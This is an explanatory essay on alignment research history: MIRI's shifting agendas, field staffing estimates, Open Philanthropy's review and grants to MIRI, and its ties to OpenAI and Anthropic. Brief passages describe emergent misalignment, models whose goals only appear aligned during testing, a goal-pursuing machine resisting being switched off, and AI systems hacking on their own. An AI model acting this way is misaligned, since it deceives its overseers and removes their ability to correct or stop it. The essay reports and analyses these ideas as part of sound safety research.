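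The work also needed larger models. Irving has recalled that he and his colleagues struggled for a while to make language models follow instructions, then decided to make the models stronger. These experiments led to InstructGPT in early 2022, and ChatGPT, released that November, used similar techniques. People still disagree about whether this work did more to make AI safe or to speed up its development. After ChatGPT, anyone with an internet connection could experiment on a capable model, which no earlier alignment researcher had been able to do.

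### What each side thinks the other gets wrong

Prosaic researchers can cite the success of Christiano's prediction about how AI would advance, as well as findings that only experiments could have produced. In 2025 researchers found that training a language model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, could make it behave badly in general, although nobody had rewarded the wider bad behaviour. Few experts had expected this "emergent misalignment", and other teams soon began investigating its causes.

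Experiments also help researchers abandon ideas. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they had performed poorly on practical tasks, and gave them lower priority. MIRI had no comparable way to check its progress, and Soares conceded in 2018 that outsiders would have to judge it mainly by abstract argument.

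Supporters of theory reply that tests on weak systems may mislead. Soares compared training to evolution, which selected humans for how many descendants they left. It produced creatures who want other things, such as company and sweet food, and who invented contraception once they were clever enough. Training might likewise produce a system whose goals only happened to match its trainers' goals during testing. Evolution produced minds without understanding them, and Soares feared that engineers could do the same. He thought that even great improvements in the reliability of existing systems would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align.

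Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists what somebody would have to believe for ordinary training to be enough to align a model. Progress would have to be smooth, networks would have to learn roughly human concepts, and a model would have to find it hard to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. Training for what people want would also have to remove what they don't want. The tone is sceptical, and many researchers who do this work wouldn't accept the whole list. Some of them think that each generation of models will help people to supervise a slightly stronger one, so that no single step has to be large. That works only if the current model is aligned and people can tell that it is.

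Theorists also hope that their results will outlast current technology. Methods for interpreting today's networks may not transfer to later systems that work very differently, whereas a theorem about any agent that plans would still hold. But a theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and the best results in agent foundations assume unlimited computing power or exact logical proof.

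People also disagree about whether realistic theories of intelligence exist at all. In the comments on one of Ngo's 2026 essays about the field's history, a critic argued that intelligence is probably too messy for theories like those of physics. A defender of theory answered that people might have said the same of motion before Newton or of life before Darwin. Another commenter, who helped create agent foundations and whom the paper on cooperating programs credits with its main result, saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems that companies are now developing. This commenter called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. That is one person's opinion, but the person knows the mathematics and had good reason to defend the field. Ngo disagrees, and hopes to apply agent foundations to neural networks.

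Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. In a forum argument in late 2021, one researcher compared MIRI to founders of cancer research who decide that no experiment on cells will ever help, find their preferred mathematics too difficult, and declare cancer incurable. Another replied that MIRI was worried about something more like ageing, and was watching people arrive with treatments for cancer. If alignment is like most engineering safety, researchers will solve it by finding and fixing faults one at a time, but if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, hundreds of people fixing faults may never solve it. The evolution argument gives a good reason to worry about the second possibility, but it doesn't show that studying idealised agents is the way to find the missing idea.

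### MIRI changes course four times

MIRI's second agenda, published in July 2016, covered machine learning. Its questions included how a system could notice that its training examples leave a concept ambiguous, and how it could pursue a goal without going to extremes. MIRI planned to hire for both agendas. But in 2017 the main researchers on the machine-learning agenda left or moved to other work, and it went largely dormant.

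MIRI (2017) told donors that its view of the strategic landscape had changed and that it was starting new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. In its review of 2017, MIRI called it "a big transitional year", with far more hands-on programming.

In November 2018 Soares explained the new directions, which were not a move towards deep learning. One aim was to find an entirely new basis for optimisation, the process by which a program searches for better solutions. MIRI wanted it to be as widely useful as gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, but much easier to understand and align. Soares warned that the work would not produce a program that could sort pictures of cats any time soon. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

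He called the purpose of all MIRI's research "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. Before nineteenth-century mathematicians clarified the concept, even brilliant people were confused by questions such as what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Today a student can learn to avoid these mistakes. He thought "optimisation" and "aiming" a system at a goal were still confused concepts, and that researchers couldn't safely steer a powerful machine while such basic terms were unclear.

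MIRI also decided to keep its new results private by default, which made the work very hard for outsiders to assess. Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would eventually give them a way to approach all the basic problems of alignment. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the effort had largely failed, in the sense that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI had published so little of it that other researchers couldn't learn much from the failure.

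MIRI's agent foundations team continued until 2024. As MIRI moved towards public advocacy for halting the development of advanced AI, its leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided on a complete separation. A MIRI employee explained that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he was glad that the research existed. Some readers found this odd, since a halt is meant to gain time and theoretical research needs time. Former team members and supporters set up a small organisation, AFFINE, to seek funding for several of them, but it raised relatively little, and they mostly kept applying for grants as individuals.

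Christiano's arguments hadn't persuaded MIRI's leaders, who had also lost faith in their own alternatives. Because of their pessimism, agent foundations lost the main institution behind it while the experimental side was hiring quickly.

### How many people still work on theory?

The 2025 edition of the Arb Research review lists papers, posts and estimated staff for most research agendas. The table below adds up its figures for three groups. Iterative alignment means adjusting a model's behaviour during and after training, as RLHF does.

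| Group | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (nine agendas) | 65 | 14–73 |
| Interpretability (fourteen agendas) | 202 | 384–934 |
| Iterative alignment | 18 | over 500 |

On these figures, theorists make up about 1% to 8% of the three groups combined. Their share of the whole field is probably lower, because the table leaves out large areas such as capability evaluations, which test what models can do. The website version of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers under that heading alone.

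Agent foundations in MIRI's sense is smaller still. Two of the nine theory agendas apply mathematics to deep learning. One looks for proofs that a training procedure would work given enough data and computing power, and the other seeks mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. Without those two, the estimate falls to between 8 and 53 people. It counts nobody for the entry headed "agent foundations", which names eight researchers, including Demski, but has no staff estimate. The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents and learning led by Vanessa Kosoy, has about three people. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, so the largest grantmaker has funded some work of this kind.

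All these numbers are rough. According to *Methodology*, the reviewers' account of how they worked, they searched for papers whose titles or abstracts contain phrases such as "AI alignment", everything by about 120 known safety researchers, and posts from specialist forums. A language model first sorted more than 3,000 links, and people then checked the results and kept 700 to 800. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda and used only public information. A similar count in 2019 would have missed most of MIRI's new research, because MIRI was keeping it private.

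Adding up the staff estimates also counts some people more than once, since the reviewers let a person appear under several agendas. Demski is listed under both agent foundations and "tiling agents", which is about systems that keep their goals when they modify themselves. The reviewers estimate 30 to 60 people each for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", and name the same ten researchers under both. One of the ten, Amodei, also runs a company.

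Theory has more than three times as many listed outputs as iterative alignment but perhaps a tenth of the staff, because theorists publish on forums while company teams mostly work on products. The figure of over 500 staff for iterative alignment is also the loosest estimate. The reviewers add "in some sense" because it includes the staff who make commercial models follow instructions. Stricter counts can be tiny. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team when the company employed around 400 people. Counting only researchers who would call their work alignment would raise the theorists' share considerably, though interpretability researchers alone would still outnumber them several times over.

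The reviews can't show the trend from year to year. They list about 200 links for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025, but the reviewers say the increase is partly because they searched more thoroughly, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) allowed only about an hour for each entry. Arb Research discloses that Coefficient Giving paid for the 2025 edition. Nothing suggests that this affected the counts, but the best public survey of the field depends on a funder that also supports much of the work it covers.

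There may be more alignment theorists now than at the end of 2016, when the whole field was tiny and some of its researchers already worked on machine learning. Since then, hundreds of people have entered alignment research, and nearly all of them have gone into experimental work.

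## How did Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's research, and was the judgement sound?

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, when it had funded few other groups working on AI risk. It found MIRI's research hard to assess because the work didn't fit any one academic subject and few people outside MIRI had thought about the problem for long, so it organised a formal review and published a long explanation of its decision. The grant was small, but by 2020 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14 million.

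### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five pieces of research from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to see what an extra recruit might contribute. This also kept out older papers that Christiano had written with MIRI, since he was now one of the people judging its research.

Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty. A paper on "inductive coherence" showed how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims while respecting the logical links between them. For example, the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true should add up to no more than one. A paper on online learning was about spotting patterns, such as how often a digit appears in π, when the answers to earlier questions may take any length of time to arrive. A draft by Vanessa Kosoy asked how well a computer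 with limited time can guess the answers to hard calculations. The fourth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty a proof-based program has in trusting its successors. Their software automatically proves theorems that let a system trust its successor's proofs, and let that successor trust the next one's, for any number of steps fixed in advance. Each extra step needs a stronger assumption about the existence of enormous infinite sets.

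Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Christopher Olah of Google. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Two of these reviewers read each paper except Fallenstein and Kumar's, for which Open Philanthropy struggled to find even one person with the right background. No outsider saw the logical induction result because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, heard a presentation on the result and wrote reviews of it.

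The outside professors judged the mathematics, and only the advisers judged whether it mattered for safety. Their questions appear in an email from Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, which Soares (2016) reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. Beckstead asked the professors whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning by a limited machine. He asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, and how much the risk from AI would fall with more work of the same kind.

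Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked to its staff many times. Finally, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well.

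Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing the work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought such a student would have done substantially more with supervision.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper got much better reviews than the other two. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. The reviewer praised the writing and called the results an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One adviser rated the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.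 The other rated it less promising than usual, because they expected AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb, not proofs. Both advisers said they weren't well qualified to judge its technical merit.

The other published reviews were less favourable. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proofs of the online learning paper, and MIRI posted clarifications. Another thought the paper added very little to what people already knew, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review.

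The comparison with a graduate student annoyed some of MIRI's supporters. One, who donated to MIRI that year, called it "bemusingly unfair". He argued that stating a new problem well is harder than filling in the details of an established field, and that a well-stated problem may be easy to solve. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had also cared about how well MIRI stated its problems. He pointed to outsiders who asked why MIRI had chosen those particular definitions and whether they captured the problem it claimed to be studying. The donor accepted the point but still gave MIRI more benefit of the doubt than Open Philanthropy did.

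### Why $500,000?

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million and two years of reserves.

Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It thought its assessment might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on the problem for years while few others did. Conventional science funders were also unlikely to support such unusual work. MIRI expected standard safety measures to fail, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people in the field to look for ways they might. It also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem early, and to compensate its senior staff for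 the time they had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's staff had little experience with machine learning. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to be associated with it.

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount partly to show other people what it thought of MIRI. It expected to offer similar sums to good academic researchers, though not to the very best.

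### Was it a fair test?

Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the outside reviewers' verdicts before he sent out the papers. The table shows the chance Soares gave to each kind of verdict, next to what happened.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer unexcited by the problem, one not very impressed |
| Online learning | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found gaps in the proofs, one thought it added little |
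| Kosoy's draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% | 65% | 25% | One reviewer, very positive |

Soares predicted the general tone well. For most of the papers, he expected the advisers to be more impressed by the progress on MIRI's own terms than by its importance for AI risk. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. He underestimated how much an expert would like Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

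MIRI also argued that unless reviewers had far more time to discuss its work, they would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If this is right, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research. But MIRI could make the same argument if its research were bad. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction and said it knew of no compelling alternative to the long conversations it was already having.

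Yudkowsky made a stronger objection in a note that Soares passed on before the review. He thought that progress in alignment at that stage mostly meant making problems clear. His example was that a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it will achieve less once it is off. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed a way to make a machine indifferent to being switched off. The proposal completely failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because people who knew about it could see that the problem was unsolved. He expected the eventual solutions to have simple cores that would look obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem.

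By that standard, asking professors how hard the results were to obtain was a poor test. But a simple idea should also be easier to explain, and MIRI had not managed to explain to Open Philanthropy why this research mattered, even after Dewey's 100 hours.

The choice of papers probably hurt MIRI more than the choice of reviewers did. Soares wrote that the papers on inductive coherence and online learning were two halves of a single result, and that neither was very compelling alone. He found it interesting that the simple method for each task clashed with the simple method for the other. Trying to reconcile the two methods had led to logical induction, which no outsider could read at the time. Soares had also listed a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns how agents can learn to predict one another when each is part of what the others must predict. He thought it had at least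 a 40% chance of impressing outsiders, more than any paper in the table. A MIRI employee later said that Open Philanthropy had left it out, and Open Philanthropy's own account doesn't mention it.

A forum critic thought MIRI should have known better than to submit technically weak papers when outsiders already doubted the technical quality of its work. But Open Philanthropy's request to favour newer staff partly explains the selection. The comparison with a graduate student is therefore based on a sample of MIRI's recent output and leaves out work that MIRI thought would look best.

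All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant. They had therefore recently published their own view of what safety research should look like when they judged whether agent foundations mattered for safety. In one review, an adviser wanted more research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to make programs too optimistic about their situations. Soares replied that such work was worthwhile, but that machine-learning researchers would do it anyway, so MIRI would add more by working on problems they ignored.

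Some evidence also counts against a simple charge of bias. Christiano, who had co-authored work with MIRI, had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than they did, and gave this as a reason to doubt its own assessment. The outside professors had no stake in *Concrete Problems*, and most of them were unimpressed too. The advisers' preferences therefore don't explain the verdict on technical quality, but they could explain the verdict on relevance, which only the advisers and Open Philanthropy's own staff were asked to judge. Few people in 2016 understood both alignment and machine learning, so a neutral panel might have been impossible to assemble, but Open Philanthropy could have added someone who favoured MIRI's approach to argue its case.

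### The bet on deep learning

The advisers agreed most strongly that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). Open Philanthropy uses "transformative" for AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

At the halfway point, the condition looks much more likely to hold than it did in 2016, because deep learning has advanced greatly. One adviser wrote in 2016 that developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and test their reliability by experiment, as AI companies now do.

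But the prediction was also that MIRI's theory wouldn't help with such machines. As far as the public record shows, nobody has used the papers in the review to make a commercial model safer. That fits the prediction but can't show whether it was right, because the theory was meant for machines more capable than today's.

Soares accepted much of the forecast, including that real AI systems would not be based on logic and that by default their builders wouldn't have a principled understanding of how they reason. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it would be to align a system smarter than humans without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

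Events have gone against MIRI on the second question, since neither its theory nor its later programme turned the industry away from deep learning. The first question is still open. Ngo cites this year's incidents of AI systems hacking on their own as a reason to doubt that experimental safety research has done well. If MIRI was right that aligning such machines needs deep theory, the advisers' prediction could come true because nobody developed the theory far enough to help.

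### Dewey's 10 per cent

In 2017 Dewey published the longer explanation that Open Philanthropy had promised. He discussed only "highly reliable agent design", the part of MIRI's agenda that tries to describe completely how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. After many conversations, he thought the best argument for this work was that people who don't know how an AI system ought to reason will make mistakes in designing it, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

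Soares replied with a comparison to the programming language C, whose designers made an apparently minor choice in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. That choice has caused security holes ever since. He did not think most flaws in an advanced AI would lead to disaster. He expected that, more often, the system wouldn't work, or the developers would see that it was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

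Dewey had three main doubts:

- **Use on real systems.** He couldn't find a case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone to design or repair a real AI system. The best-known such description, AIXI, is a formula for an ideal learning agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. Soares thought probability theory was a better comparison, since it helps researchers understand why many machine-learning methods work.
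- **Support among AI researchers.** Few of them championed the work, although several had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify human values.
- **A better alternative.** Dewey thought researchers could train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied heavily on Christiano's writings here. A system wouldn't need a perfect model of human wishes, because even a rough one would tell it not to harm its user and to ask when unsure. If the lack of theory did cause problems, he expected some of them to appear first in weaker systems, while there was still time to respond.

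Dewey gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, assuming they did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to around 10% after considering the alternatives. He would not go as low as 1%, because he respected MIRI's researchers and they were much more optimistic than he was.

He also asked whether AI researchers were ignoring good work because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He was fairly sure this had happened in philosophy, where he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance that few professional philosophers had taken up. He didn't think this explained the reaction to MIRI's AI research. He said the biggest single piece of evidence was probably the assessment of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who understood alignment well and still weren't convinced.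 His essay explains the 2016 verdict in more detail but doesn't independently confirm it, because it relies on the same advisers.

Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size. He thought its research might prove important, that other funders would neglect it, and that money could expand it immediately. But he also thought the research would attract fewer AI researchers to alignment than other work would, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

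### Larger grants, with the same reservations

Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI much more money.

| Awarded | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| February 2019, increased that November | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million |
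| **Total** | **$14,606,250** | | |

Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. It paid another $50,000 through MIRI for AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about AI, so that money didn't support MIRI's own research.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing the grant in 2017. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so a larger one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It aimed to supply about half of MIRI's budget.

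The renewal relied on much less evidence than the original decision. Twelve reviewers had informed the first grant of $500,000, but one more reviewer was largely responsible for the renewal at $1.25 million a year. This can be reasonable for a long shot, because when most experts expect a project to fail, the opinion of one well-informed expert who sees great promise in it may matter more than the average. But a funder who consults enough experts will probably find an enthusiast eventually, and outsiders couldn't check this one's reasons. When a critic asked for them, Open Philanthropy replied that it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's name or arguments.

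From 2019, Open Philanthropy explained its grants to MIRI only briefly. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) refers readers to past write-ups for the pros and cons. Open Philanthropy based the amount on the combined judgements of a committee it had set up to support organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. It used the same committee and gave nearly the same explanation for the 2020 grant, which was almost three times as large. By then MIRI was keeping much of its new research private. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had learned something encouraging about the research or just had more money to allocate.

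The last grant and the rest of the 2019 money together came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2020). Good Ventures' part of the grant was $6,243,750 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2020). The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's work. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with that partnership, and other funders covered his share.

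Because of its cautious decision in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $1.75 million over the first two years instead of the $3 million in the larger plan, assuming it spread the 2017 grant evenly over three years. By 2020 Open Philanthropy alone was giving MIRI more than the total budget at which Soares had once said he would stop worrying about fundraising.

### Did the money follow prestige?

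Ngo argued in 2026 that Karnofsky had matched the size of grants to the recipients' conventional prestige. He thinks MIRI's early warnings about AI showed that it understood the problem unusually well, so a funder willing to risk many failures for a few great successes should have given it more money than it could use.

Ngo cites Karnofsky's own account of why he dismissed MIRI's arguments after first hearing them in 2007. Karnofsky later wrote that the most important fact for him was MIRI's "lack of impressive endorsements" from relevant experts. He changed his mind after several prominent people praised *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ngo thinks Karnofsky then repeated the mistake by giving most of his AI safety money to prestigious institutions.

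Ngo compares MIRI's $500,000 with grants about twice as large to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and ten times as large to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley in 2016. These differences look less stark given that Russell's grant covered five years, so it was only about twice as large per year, and that the Future of Life Institute used its money to help fund research by many groups. Kumar, for instance, continued his work with MIRI on a grant from the institute.

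For 2017, Ngo counts $3.75 million for MIRI, almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. On these figures MIRI received 8.6% of the total, which supports his claim that it got less than a tenth. Without the OpenAI grant, MIRI's share would be 27%. His claim for that year therefore depends mostly on the OpenAI grant, which also gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board.

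Ngo also says the 2016 grant was to a significant extent compensation for taking part in the review. Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason, but said it would not have justified the full amount.

Ngo's account of Dewey's essay is partly right. Dewey did see limited support among AI researchers as a mark against MIRI's research, and he wanted to fund work that would draw more of them into the field. Such a funder will tend to favour what established researchers already respect. Ngo describes this as deferring to the taste of people who didn't yet take the risk seriously. But Dewey gave great weight to the four technical advisers, who did take it seriously, and he had his own reasons for doubting that the theory would apply to real machines.

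The size of the organisations may explain some of the difference too. MIRI was spending only about $2 million a year in 2016, so a grant as large as Russell's would have covered more than two years of its costs. Ngo's best reply is that early funding matters more than later funding. The field was tiny in 2016, and what Open Philanthropy funded then helped determine what newcomers thought alignment research was. MIRI's larger grants came after other approaches had become established.

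Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who has also worked on decision theory, objected that Ngo was judging only one side's mistakes. Dai argued that MIRI had long planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, and that more money in 2016 would have supported this plan, which he considered a bad one. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still intended this in 2016, Dai said that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and that he could recall no clear retraction until much later. He also said that a former MIRI researcher had told him, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt to build AGI. Dai added that MIRI had by then moved towards a more limited AGI, meant for one decisive task.

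Ngo answered that MIRI's plan would at least have failed harmlessly, because its first step was to solve agent foundations. MIRI's statements to Open Philanthropy partly support him. It wanted to spend the extra money first on more researchers and then on $5 million in prizes for solving open technical problems, so a larger grant in 2016 would probably have paid for more mathematics, at least at first. Dai's broader doubt about MIRI's judgement is harder to dismiss. Only ten months after Open Philanthropy awarded its largest grant to MIRI, MIRI reported that its private research programme had largely failed.

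## What ties joined the main funder to OpenAI and Anthropic?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. The grant was about twice the total Open Philanthropy gave MIRI for research between 2016 and 2020. It gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, and two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers already worked at OpenAI. Four years later one of them, Dario Amodei, co-founded Anthropic.

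### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. Karnofsky would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for basic research, early study of the policy problems that AI might cause, and alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

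OpenAI had first asked only for funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy answered with the larger proposal because it wanted to get close to the few organisations in industry that were openly trying to build transformative AI, employed leading researchers and were advancing the state of the art. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. If safety research were done at such organisations, it would look more respectable and researchers could make careers in it. Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

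That last argument explains much of the difference in size between this grant and MIRI's. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would do more good than "supporting any particular line of research". A funder who believes this will pay more to work closely with a leading lab than to support a good research plan elsewhere. So the size of the grant is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of OpenAI's alignment research in 2017.

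How much the $30 million mattered to OpenAI depends on the total we compare it with. It was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI said its backers had committed when it launched in 2015. But that figure was partly meant to impress. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the founders, had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", in an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

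OpenAI's nonprofit received much less, no more than $133.2 million from its founding through 2021. CCStartup credits this commonly cited figure to Mark Harris of TechCrunch, who took it from OpenAI's tax filings. Open Philanthropy's $30 million is 22.5% of that total. Fortune reports that OpenAI later gave its own numbers, under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. Those add up to roughly $135 million, which is close to Harris's figure.

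The second percentage better reflects how much the grant mattered at the time. In 2018 the nonprofit's expenses were $51 million, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, so that year's instalment would have covered about a fifth of them. In 2019 OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invested $1 billion, after which no philanthropist's grant could have mattered much to its budget.

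### The advisers' position

At the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also its technical advisers. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisory role bears more directly on the decision than the house or the engagement, though readers have paid more attention to those. Open Philanthropy said it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most important organisations "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". So it relied on a small group that included two OpenAI employees to judge OpenAI's importance. It did not disclose what each adviser had said, or whether the two stepped aside when the others discussed the grant. OpenAI staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before publication.

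The judgement was right, since OpenAI became at least as important as the advisers expected. This does not show whether $30 million bought useful influence over it.

### What came of the board seat

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat.

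Critics of the grant on alignment researchers' forums see this as its failure. They add that the partnership made OpenAI look more responsible than it was and encouraged safety-minded people to take jobs there. One critic estimated that the same money could have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for roughly a decade, based on MIRI's 2017 fundraiser, or about four years, based on its 2020 figures. Defenders answer that Open Philanthropy was paying for a say in how OpenAI was run. They argue that directors who could dismiss the chief executive had power, even if they used it badly, and that nobody could have known in 2017 how the attempt would end.

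This argument is about governance, and there is hardly any evidence that the board seat affected OpenAI's research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had "resulted in concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", with an informal review each year and a deeper one after three. It does not appear to have published an answer. The timing also suggests that the grant did not create OpenAI's alignment work. The backflip experiment on learning from human feedback appeared in June 2017, three months after the grant was announced, so the researchers had almost certainly begun it before Karnofsky attended a board meeting.

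### Ties to Anthropic

Chris Olah, another of the four advisers who had judged MIRI's research, co-founded Anthropic with the Amodeis. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic early the next year. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written some of Open Philanthropy's best-known work on AI risk, joined in November 2025.

Karnofsky's new job gives him influence over Anthropic's rules, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models grow more powerful. In 2026 Anthropic dropped many of the policy's commitments, among them a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. It argued that keeping that promise while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. According to *AI #163*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Karnofsky argued for the change and now thinks the specific commitments were a mistake.

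Moskovitz also has a financial tie to Anthropic, having invested in its first funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. The press reported in 2025 that the stake was worth about $500 million and that he had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not profit from it personally. It is presumably worth much more now that Anthropic is public. The transfer removes personal profit as a motive for favouring the company, but if Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give the proceeds away, a rise in Anthropic's share price still increases the amount they can give.

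In response to such conflicts, Open Philanthropy disclosed the 2017 relationships, Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, and Moskovitz transferred his shares. Disclosure lets outsiders discount a decision but leaves the same people making it, whereas recusal or departure removes the conflicted person. In at least one case, a tie seems to have cost a group money. By one critic's account, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants because of his personal connection to a grantmaker there.

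None of these measures deals well with friendship, which some critics consider a stronger influence than shares. They think staff with friends at Anthropic will be slow to fund people who want to stop the company. This could happen without anyone making a corrupt decision, and it could affect a grant with no listed conflict. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, so fewer colleagues are in a position to notice.

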